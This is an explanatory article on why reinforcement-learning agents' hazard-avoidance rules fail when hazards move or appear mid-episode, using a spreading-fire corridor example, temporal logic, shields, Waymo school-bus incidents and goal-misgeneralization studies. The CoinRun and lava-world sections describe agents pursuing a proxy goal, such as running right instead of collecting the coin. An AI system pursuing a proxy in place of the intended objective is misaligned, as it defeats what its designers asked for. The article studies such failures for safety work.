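# Why a reinforcement learning agent's avoidance rule can fail when hazards change during an episode

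## Avoidance rules and how agents are trained to follow them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many of the tasks people want to use it for have an avoidance rule. For example, a drone should never hit a building, and a robot that is not waterproof should never drive into water. A trained program can follow such a rule consistently while the hazard behaves as it did in training. If the hazard moves, spreads or appears partway through a run, the same program may run into it for any of several reasons. Distinguishing these reasons requires a fairly exact account of how the program learns and what the rule prohibits.

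### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. A policy is the learned mapping from the agent's observations to its actions. It may assign a probability to each action, so that the agent sometimes turns left and sometimes right at the same spot.

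Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of test environments, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down, but a move into a wall leaves it where it was. In the grids that have a goal cell, entering it gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A route of ten moves therefore gives a total of 40 and a route of fourteen gives 36, so an agent that maximises its total reward will learn the shorter one. One of the grids also contains lava, which the agent must avoid on its way to the goal.

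The agent starts without any of this information. Leike and colleagues trained their agents for 1 million steps on each grid. In nearly all the grids, the agent using a learning algorithm called Rainbow at first moved entirely at random, and the share of random moves then fell steadily to one in a hundred over 900,000 steps. These random moves, called exploration, let the agent discover which actions earn reward, but they also lead it into the lava. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on the best of its knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action.

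The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function *R* and a transition function *P*, where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The model uses probabilities because an action does not always have its intended result. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone in a southwest wind. If it heads north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it northeast into a building.

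"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The state must therefore contain enough information to determine them. In a grid where fire is spreading, it must include the agent's cell and either the fire's position or, if the fire follows a fixed schedule, the time. The agent may well observe only part of the state, in which case its policy depends on less information than the model's probabilities do.

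What the agent tries to maximise is its expected return. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with *γ* = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways an episode might turn out, weighted by their probability.

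### Stating the rule

Atomic propositions and a labelling function connect an avoidance rule, which is a statement, to the numerical quantities described so far. An atomic proposition is a simple statement that is either true or false in a given state, such as "hazard" or "goal". The labelling function *L*: *S* → 2^*AP* maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, where *AP* is the finite set of atomic propositions and 2^*AP* is the set of all its subsets. In the lava grid, *L* assigns {hazard} to a lava cell, {goal} to the goal cell and the empty set to plain floor. The hazard region is the set of states whose label contains "hazard". Because a state can include the time, the hazard region can differ from one step to the next.

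An episode produces a sequence of states, called a path, and the labelling function turns the path into a sequence of labels, called a trace (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026, *RECREG*). An agent that crosses two floor cells and then steps into lava generates the trace ∅, ∅, {hazard}. Rules apply to traces, so they cannot refer to anything the labelling function leaves out, even if it is obvious in the underlying state. Some systems also label actions. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does so in a mine-drainage example, where the rules have to mention whether the pump is on.

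The rules are formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced an earlier form of it around 1960 to study tense and the open future, and computer scientists later used it to specify how programs should behave. Linear temporal logic, the version common in reinforcement learning, adds four operators to "not" (¬), "and" and "or".

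| Formula | Reading | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X *p* | next, *p* | *p* is true at step *i* + 1 |
| *p* U *q* | *p* until *q* | *q* is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and *p* is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| F *p* | eventually *p* | *p* is true at some step *j* ≥ *i* |
| G *p* | always *p* | *p* is true at every step *j* ≥ *i* |

Only X and U are strictly necessary, because F and G can be defined from them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines F *p* as "true until *p*" and G *p* as ¬F¬*p*, meaning that *p* never fails. The operators can also be nested. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the formula G(*r* or X *g*), which is true if at every step either *r* holds now or *g* holds one step later.

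"Until" is stronger than in everyday English because it requires the second event to happen. The formula (¬hazard) U goal is true only if the agent reaches the goal and there is no hazard at any step before that. What happens afterwards does not affect whether the formula is true. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so F goal is true whether the agent reaches the goal at step 3 or step 3 million.

The avoidance rule in its plainest form is G ¬hazard. Read aloud, it is "always, not hazard", or in fuller English, "at this step and at every later step, the agent is not in a hazard region". At the first step of an episode, the formula covers the whole episode. An equivalent form is ¬F hazard: it is not the case that the agent eventually enters a hazard. One detail differs from the older usage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains, Prior read G as "it will always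 be the case that", which covers later moments only. On his reading, an agent standing in fire at this moment could satisfy G ¬hazard by leaving at once and staying out. In linear temporal logic the present step counts, and that agent has already broken the rule. (The definitions assume traces that go on for ever. Episodes end, so the usual convention is to treat the last state as repeating indefinitely.)

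G ¬hazard is a safety formula, which Alshiekh and colleagues describe as stating that "something bad should never happen". Formally, every trace that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For G ¬hazard, any opening stretch that contains a "hazard" label is a bad prefix. F goal is not a safety formula, because the agent may still reach the goal after any finite stretch without it. Some safety formulas require memory to check. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a valve that opens must stay open for at least three seconds, so a monitor has to track when it opened. Checking G ¬hazard requires no memory, because the current state's label shows whether the agent is breaking the rule now.

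A formula is true or false of a single trace, but a policy can produce many different traces when the environment is uncertain, for example because of wind. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require a policy to satisfy the formula with a probability of at least *λ*. With *λ* = 0.99, a policy can break the rule in one episode in a hundred and still meet the specification.

### Three ways to bring the rule into training

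The learning loop works with rewards and actions and cannot use a formula directly, so designers have to translate the avoidance rule into another form. Könighofer and colleagues sort the methods into those that reshape the reward, those that add a separate cost function, and those that block unsafe actions at run time.

**Penalty.** The designer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent enters a hazard. In the lava grid from *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), stepping on lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode, so the agent also forfeits the 50 points at the goal. The size of the penalty matters because the agent weighs it against everything else that affects its reward. Suppose lava did not end the episode, crossing one lava cell lost the agent 3 points, and going round took four extra steps that lost it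 1 point each. The agent would then earn more by crossing. Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety.

With a **cost limit**, the designer keeps safety out of the reward and counts it separately. A cost function assigns, say, 1 to each entry into a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit *d*. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. A Markov decision process with such costs and limits is called a constrained Markov decision process.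 When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of test environments for this approach, it gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance, as with a penalty, and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. With a cost limit, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Algorithms that do this are called Lagrangian methods.

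A shield is a component that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning, describe placing one either after or before the agent. A shield placed after the agent checks each proposed action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In either position, the shield should interfere as little as possible, so an agent that never attempts anything unsafe behaves as if there were no shield. Replacing actions can confuse learning, because the agent may attribute the replacement's reward to the action it proposed. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. Engineers compute a shield from the rule and a model of the environment, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

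Goodall and Belardinelli divide methods more coarsely, into those that put safety into the learning objective, such as penalties and cost limits, and those that modify the agent's actions from outside, such as shields. After training, a penalty or cost limit affects behaviour only through the policy it helped to form. Unless someone adds a separate check, nothing then compares the agent's next move with the rule. A shield can stay in the loop and keep checking, which is the main reason researchers who need guarantees prefer it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for instance, grant that Lagrangian methods often work well in experiments, but object that these methods cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

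### A corridor with a spreading fire

A small example applies these definitions to a hazard that changes during an episode. A corridor has nine cells in a row, numbered 0 to 8. The agent starts in cell 0 at time 0. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell in either direction, and it finishes when it reaches cell 8. Every move succeeds, so nothing in the example is random.

The fire starts in cell 8 at time 5. Its front then advances two cells per step toward cell 0, and every cell behind it keeps burning. The fire cannot enter cell 0.

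| Time | Burning cells | Cells free of fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | none | 0 to 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 to 7 |
| 6 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 5 |
| 7 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 3 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 0 and 1 |
| 9 and later | 1 to 8 | 0 |

The fire follows this timetable whatever the agent does, so two numbers are enough to describe a state: the agent's cell *c* and the time *t*. The labelling function assigns "goal" to every state with *c* = 8, and "hazard" to every state in which cell *c* is burning at time *t*. From time 5 onward, cell *c* is burning if *c* is at least 1 and at least 8 − 2(*t* − 5). For example, cell 6 has no hazard label at time 5 but has one at time 6, and cell 8 has both labels from time 5 onward. The agent and the fire move simultaneously, and only their positions at whole time steps count, so the agent breaks G ¬hazard if it is in a burning cell at any whole time step.

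## Which hazards a rule refers to: those at the start, now, or later

Suppose the agent in the corridor walks straight towards the goal, moving one cell per time step, and enters cell 6 at time 6, just as the fire arrives there. Whether it has broken G ¬hazard depends on which moment's fire counts as "hazard". The labelling function, not the formula, determines this, and designers can choose that function in at least three ways.

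### Frozen, current and predicted labels

The set *H*ₜ consists of the cells burning at time *t*. In the corridor, *H*₀ is empty and *H*₆ contains cells 6 to 8.

With frozen labels, the designer marks the hazardous cells once, before the agent starts, and never revises them, as on a floor plan with the danger areas drawn in. The state (*c*, *t*) has the label "hazard" exactly when *c* is in *H*₀. With current labels, which the corridor already has, the state has the label when *c* is in *H*ₜ. With predicted labels, it has the label when *c* is in any of the sets *H*ₜ to *H*ₜ₊ₖ, where *k* is the number of steps the designer looks ahead.

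Here is the end of the walk under frozen and current labels.

| Time | Agent's cell | Burning cells | Frozen labels | Current labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | none | none | none |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | none | none |
| 6 | 6 | 6 to 8 | none | hazard |
| 7 | 7 | 4 to 8 | none | hazard |
| 8 | 8 | 2 to 8 | goal | goal, hazard |

Nothing burns at time 0, so under frozen labels no cell is ever a hazard. The walk satisfies G ¬hazard even though the agent stands in fire at three time steps before reaching the goal. Any other walk would satisfy the rule too. A penalty computed from these labels would never apply, a cost function would total zero, and a shield would allow every move.

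Under current labels, the trace has six empty entries, for times 0 to 5, followed by {hazard}. That is a bad prefix, so the rule is broken at time 6, which is the correct verdict. Current labels also mean that no route to the goal obeys the rule, because the agent cannot reach cell 8 before time 8 and cell 8 burns from time 5 onward. The best policy that obeys the rule is therefore to give up on the goal, whereas under frozen labels it is to walk there.

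Predicted labels give a warning before the fire arrives. If *k* is 2, the agent's state at time 5 already has a hazard label, because cell 5 will be burning at time 7. Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings but rules out more cells. Every cell except cell 0 eventually burns, so with unlimited lookahead cells 1 to 8 are all hazards from the start and the agent is never allowed to leave cell 0. Prediction is also unusually easy in this corridor, because the fire follows a fixed schedule. If the designer has only a forecast, predicted labels can mark cells that never burn and miss cells that do.

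An experiment with simulated traffic suggests how much this choice can matter. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that constraints fixed at design time can become outdated or needlessly strict as conditions change. In the test, cars merged onto a highway, and traffic conditions, such as density and the aggressiveness of other drivers, had a 30% chance of changing after each episode. The collision rate was 17.52% with no safety constraint, 6.72% with a fixed constraint, 2.74% with one adapted to the traffic conditions, and 0.21% with the full forecasting method. The fixed constraint led to 32 times as many collisions as the full method, even though it kept the cars about twice as far apart at their closest.

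Forecasting alone accounts for little of that improvement. Without the step that widens the forecast to allow for its past errors, the rate was 2.03%, compared with 2.74% with no forecasting. That step produced most of the remaining gain. The other cars moved, but traffic conditions stayed constant within each episode, so the test does not show what happens when a constraint becomes outdated partway through.

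### How hazards change

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a change between episodes inter-episode and a change during an episode intra-episode. When all changes are inter-episode, an agent may face a different hazard region in each episode, but the region stays the same until that episode ends. Even these changes are hard for an agent without protection. In Tomashevskiy's test, one standard learning algorithm had a collision rate of 5.55% when conditions never changed and 19.12% when they changed after half of all episodes.

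Success with changes between episodes is little evidence that an agent can handle changes within one. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt to recent experience without further training, Run and Ding (2026) point out that a model can generalise well to a new task that stays fixed and still fail when the task changes halfway through an episode. The agent then has evidence from before and after the change, and must work out which of it still applies. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on tasks that change at irregular intervals within episodes.

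Changes within an episode also differ in how an agent can learn of them. The corridor fire is scheduled, so an agent that observes the time can learn when each cell becomes dangerous without seeing the fire. If the fire instead broke out at a random moment and the agent could see which cells were burning, it would have to react after the fire started, and reacting takes steps. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods generally provide no explicit criterion for when the environment is changing faster than the agent can safely adapt.

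A change is hidden if the agent's observations don't reveal it. In a corridor full of smoke, the agent would observe the same thing whether or not cell 6 was burning, so its policy could not treat the two cases differently. Acting cautiously in every case can still help. Leike and colleagues suggest choosing the path that stays furthest from the hazard as it was in training, which protects against changes that occur between sensor readings.

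Finally, a hazard may respond to the agent. For example, a fire may spread faster when the agent opens a door, or another driver may brake when the agent's car moves in. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, separates passive causes of change, which operate regardless of the agent's behaviour, from active ones, which depend on it. Records of where a responsive hazard went in earlier runs are a poor guide to a new policy, because changing the policy changes the hazard. A responsive hazard may also be visible or hidden, so a full description of a test has to cover whether the hazard responds to the agent, whether it is visible, and whether it changes gradually or abruptly.

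### Hazards that move and hazards that come into view

To the agent, a fire that has just started looks the same as an old fire it has just noticed. Suppose cell 6 has been burning since time 0, the fire never spreads, and the agent can see only one cell ahead. The agent first observes the fire when it reaches cell 5, although the hazard region has not changed. If the designer's labels came from a true map of the corridor, even frozen labels would mark cell 6. If they came from the agent's own sensors, the hazard label would appear at time 5, and in a log of the run it would look as if a fire had broken out then.

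The two situations call for different responses. An agent that stops in cell 5 stays safe from the stationary fire in cell 6. In the original corridor, stopping in cell 5 gains it only one step, because the front reaches that cell at time 7. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, accordingly develops separate methods for stationary surroundings that a robot sees only in part and for moving obstacles. In stationary surroundings, the danger comes from the robot's own speed and the range of its sensors. When an obstacle moves, the robot also has to predict its motion. In both cases, a robot that has not yet hit an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it.

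### From obedience in training to obedience in use

People who deploy a trained agent often infer, explicitly or not, that because it obeyed the rule in training, it will obey it in use. This inference requires at least four further premises, and a changing hazard can make each of them false.

| Premise | What makes it false | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The labels keep their meaning: "hazard" still marks what is dangerous | The rule names the wrong region | Frozen labels mark no cell while cells 6 to 8 burn |
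| The policy responds to the hazard itself | The agent learned places instead of hazards | In training only cell 8 ever burned, and the agent learned to stay out of cell 8 |
| The agent complied in every relevant run | The constraint held only on average | Fire broke out in one training episode in 200, and the agent burned each time |
| An escape still exists | Every available action now leads into a hazard, at once or later | At time 5 the agent in cell 5 is not burning but cannot outrun the front |

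An agent can have correct information about a hazard and still fail to avoid it. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on a grid that represents an island, where a robot breaks if it enters the water. The water never moved, and at every step they supplied the robot's accurate distance to the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm could use this information.

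The third premise depends on which runs count as relevant. A thousand clean episodes without a fire provide evidence about how the agent walks down a corridor, but very little about how it would respond to a fire.

A wrong assumption about the environment can undermine several premises at once. If a designer assumes the front advances one cell per step but it advances two, the predicted labels will be wrong, and an agent that relied on them may run out of escapes. A shield removes the need for the second and third premises, but its guarantee depends on the same kind of assumption.

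All four failures can end with the agent in a burning cell, but a log of the run helps to tell them apart. If the state in which the agent burned has no hazard label, the labels were at fault. If it has one, the next check is whether any sequence of actions would have kept the agent safe from the moment the fire broke out. If none would, the agent could no longer escape by then, though its own earlier choice may be the reason. If a safe sequence existed, the next check is the training record. If the agent also burned in some training episodes with fire, it never fully complied with the rule. If training contained no spreading fire, the policy most likely responds to something that merely coincided with the hazard.

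### A lane that becomes forbidden

Under traffic law, a stopped school bus can create a hazard region that appears and disappears within minutes. In every US state, cars travelling in either direction must stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). On wider or divided roads, the rule varies by state. The lane beside the bus is forbidden only while the bus signals a stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. A map drawn in advance can't show when the lane is forbidden, so a car needs current labels, and the correct label depends on the road layout and the state as well as on the bus.

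Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken this rule. They are not pure reinforcement learning agents. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model compressed into smaller ones that run on the car, with reinforcement learning in simulation as one part of the training, and a separate onboard layer that checks planned trajectories. The incidents are still useful here because official records show in some detail which step between hazard and action failed.

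In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street towards a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. In the terms used above, this hazard came into the car's view rather than appearing in front of it.

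Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software has features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. The rule against blocking priority vehicles had overridden the rule to stay stopped. A failure to recognise the bus does not explain why the cars drove on, because they had already stopped or were stopping for it.

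Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a loading school bus for a different reason, which the National Transportation Safety Board gives in its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This was a current label, read at the right moment, with the wrong value. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million such violations by drivers each year.)

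On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish why the problem evidently continued after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car.

In response to flooding, Waymo adopted an approach closer to predicted labels. In April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, one of its cars detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's interim remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This resembles a long lookahead in the corridor and has the same drawback, since some of the excluded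 roads will be dry. After Waymo cars proved prone to entering closed construction zones on freeways, the company took the broader interim measure of restricting freeway driving, according to NHTSA.

### Specification problems and robustness problems

Researchers often ask whether a safety failure lies in what the designers asked for or in how well the agent delivers it. Leike and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing two functions in each of their test grids. The agent observes the reward function but not the performance function, which measures what the designers actually want. They define a failure as a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. They class the lava grid, in which the lava shifts between training and testing, as a robustness problem because both functions penalize touching lava equally.

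By this definition, the corridor with frozen labels is a specification problem. A reward function that bases its penalty on those labels subtracts nothing when the agent burns, but the designers would give the run a very low score. If the penalty uses current labels, the reward function agrees with the designers' scoring. If the agent still burns, perhaps because no fire ever spread during its training, it has a robustness problem.

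Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve priority over robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust earns more reward, so learning tends to correct robustness problems, but a faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to correct it. This argument holds for an agent that keeps learning in the conditions where it fails. But designers commonly stop training before use, and an agent whose policy is then fixed cannot learn from the first spreading fire it meets. Its robustness problem persists just as a specification problem would.

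Specification and robustness problems are also hard to tell apart when training never included the change. Suppose every training episode in the corridor ended by time 4. Frozen and current labels agree on every state the agent visited, so the two reward functions would have produced the same rewards and, with the same random choices, the same policy. Both agents would burn at time 6. The agent with frozen labels has a specification problem and the agent with current labels has a robustness problem, but they differ only in what the labelling function would have returned in states that never came up. If the designers add episodes with a spreading fire, the agent with current labels can learn to keep clear, but the agent with frozen labels will keep walking to the goal.

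Whether the specification itself was wrong can also depend on how abstractly it is stated. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) keeps the high-level safety goal stable and lets the concrete constraints change with present and predicted conditions. If the specification is "do not burn", an outdated list of burning cells is an error in applying it, but if the list is the specification, the specification itself is wrong. The school-bus recall has the same ambiguity. The software prioritized clearing the road over waiting for the bus, which looks like a mistake in what the designers asked for. Yet by Waymo's account, the software already had that priority before August 2025, and it caused no trouble of this kind until a change in how the software predicted other vehicles.

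## Learning to avoid places instead of hazards

An agent can learn the wrong rule even when its labels are correct. Suppose lava fills the same four cells of a grid in every training episode. One policy checks whether the next cell contains lava and, if so, goes around it. Another ignores the lava and avoids those four cells by their coordinates. The two policies make the same moves as long as the lava stays in those cells.

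A policy's expected return depends only on what it does in the states it can reach during training. If two policies act identically in all of those states, they produce the same paths with the same probabilities, so their expected returns are equal and training has no other basis for preferring one of them. Longer training does not change this, because every extra episode rewards both policies equally. A larger penalty or a stricter cost limit does not help either, because both policies avoid the lava equally well.

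In practice, which policy the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a proxy for the intended objective when the proxy uses simpler features or brings reward more often. Coordinates are probably a simple feature for a grid agent because it already needs to know its position to reach the goal.

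### The lava world

Leike and colleagues tested how agents perform when lava moves after training. In the training grid, a bridge crosses a lake of lava between the agent and the goal. In the test grid, the bridge is randomly shifted one cell up or down. The agents trained only on the original grid, for 1 million steps.

The agents did badly on the task, with average returns of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, the other algorithm in the study. Both averages are below the lowest score a successful run can get, which is about −50 for reaching the goal on the last permitted step. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that spends all 100 steps against a wall scores −100 but satisfies the avoidance rule, G ¬hazard. The average returns therefore show that the agents failed at the task, but not how often they broke the rule.

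The agents observed the contents of every cell at every step, so they could see the lava's new position from the start. But most of the lava cells had never changed during training, and a network cannot learn what a constant input means. Its first layer multiplies each input by a weight. If an input never varies, adjusting its weight has the same effect as adjusting the fixed number that the layer adds, so the weight ends up at a largely arbitrary value. When a lava cell turns into floor, the weight multiplies a new number and shifts the output in a way that training never corrected. This may explain the erratic behaviour that Leike and colleagues saw, although they did not test the explanation.

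The result dates from 2017 and comes from small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, so it is weak evidence about how current agents would do on the same grid. However, the tie between the two policies does not depend on network size.

The bridge in this experiment shifted after training and then stayed still throughout each test run, so an agent could in principle look at the grid once, choose a route and follow it. A bridge that moved during the run would be harder to cross, because a route chosen at the first step could go out of date and the agent would have to keep checking. A single look at the grid also would not show which way the bridge was moving. The agent could also face situations that never arise with a still bridge, such as being halfway across when the floor ahead turns to lava.

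### A wrong goal or plain incompetence

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail under distribution shift. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. To find out what the agent was pursuing, they made the wall at the end passable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Training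 had led the agent to pursue moving right instead of the coin, while its reward estimates had come to favour reaching the wall.

The agent remained good at getting past obstacles. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, describes both stationary lava and moving monsters. Each training level had a new layout, so the obstacles changed from level to level while the coin stayed at the end. The agent applied what it learned about obstacles to new levels, but not what it learned about the coin, as the tie argument predicts.

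The follow-up also shows how luck can hide this kind of failure. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the normally trained agent did only 3.63% better, plausibly because it was better at surviving. Similarly, an agent that ignores hazards will often avoid hitting them by chance. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent responds to hazards unless it is compared with the rate for a policy that cannot perceive them.

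Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path *τ*, one in which an agent was pursuing some objective *R* and one in which a "device" *d* was following fixed rules without an objective.

*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ_*R* *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ_*d* *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*_dev(*d*)

Each *η* term is the prior probability of an objective or device, meaning how plausible it is before anyone sees the path. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and *p*_agt(*τ*) is on average greater than *p*_dev(*τ*). In a small grid, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else.

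By this standard, the lava failure looks mostly like incompetence. Bumping into one wall for 100 steps serves no plausible objective. Running at the lava is more ambiguous, because an agent competently crossing where the bridge used to be would look much the same. Leike and colleagues report average returns, which can't distinguish the two explanations. But Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and that without it, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions. The lava agents trained on one grid, so they may have learned only a route, rather than which hazards or places to avoid. One way to test this would be to put such an agent next to harmless floor that used to be lava, since an agent that had learned to avoid places would detour around it.

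The right fix depends on whether the agent lacks skill or has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of how the environment works should reduce capability failures, but may make things worse if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal. More skill might have helped the agents that bumped into walls, but it would not help an agent that already skilfully avoids the wrong four cells.

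### Training on many layouts

The obvious remedy is to move the lava between training episodes. Suppose the lava is somewhere new in a share *p* of the episodes, and that in those episodes the policy that looks for lava earns Δ more, on average, than the policy that avoids fixed coordinates. Over all episodes, the difference in expected return is

*J*(looks for lava) − *J*(avoids coordinates) = *p*Δ

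With a fixed hazard, *p* is 0 and the policies earn the same score. If *p* is 0.02 and Δ is 50 points, the policy that looks for lava earns one more point per episode on average. This advantage is small, but it can now affect training.

Experiments with goals suggest that a little variety in an object's position during training can be enough to keep an agent from learning the place instead of the object. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and further gains when they did so in more levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

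In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent relied on location unless that region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner and then looking around works well when the cheese is always near the corner.

All of these experiments moved something the agent was supposed to reach. The closest evidence for hazards comes from the obstacles in CoinRun, where agents trained on varied levels seem to have learned to avoid the obstacles themselves rather than particular places.

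Success on new layouts can still be misleading if they are similar to the training layouts. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chessboard on which goals appear only on black squares during training. A goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by blending what it learned for the neighbouring squares. A goal or hazard outside the familiar area is a much harder test. Leike and colleagues deliberately avoided training their agents on many lava grids, because the test grid would then no longer have required strong generalization. A designer who mainly wants a safe agent has reason to vary the training layouts, but must know in advance roughly where hazards can appear.

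### New layouts at each reset do not teach motion

If the layout changes only between episodes, a policy that treats the hazard's current position as permanent earns the same reward as one that accounts for where the hazard is heading, because nothing moves during an episode. *NS-Gym* (2025), a toolkit for simulating changing environments, calls this training setup a contextual Markov decision process, the special case of a non-stationary Markov decision process in which all changes happen between episodes.

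Suppose the agent in the corridor trained with a fire in a different set of cells in each episode, but the fire never spread. At time 5 it is standing in cell 4 and sees cell 8 start to burn. It waits, because a fire four cells away was harmless in training. At time 6 the fire covers cells 6 to 8, and at time 7 it reaches cell 4. If the agent had turned back at time 5, moving one cell per time step, it would have stayed ahead of the fire and reached cell 0 at time 9. If it had turned back only at time 6, it would have burned in cell 2 at time 8. The agent has learned to respond to the fire's current position, not just to avoid particular places, but it responds too late.

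Whether such a policy fails should therefore depend on how fast the hazard moves. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation* (2025) describes a robot navigation policy that was trained in scenes without moving obstacles and then tested in crowds without further training. The robot rarely hit slow pedestrians, but collisions increased significantly as the pedestrians walked faster.

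*ClearNav* (2026) reports a similar result for two quadrotor flight policies trained without moving obstacles. The training objective accounted for the drone's distance from obstacles at each moment but not for how the obstacles moved. Neither policy could handle fast obstacles. One had learned to slow down near walls, which can be the wrong response to an obstacle closing in at 5 metres per second, when the safe choice may be to accelerate away.

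### Training with hazards that move

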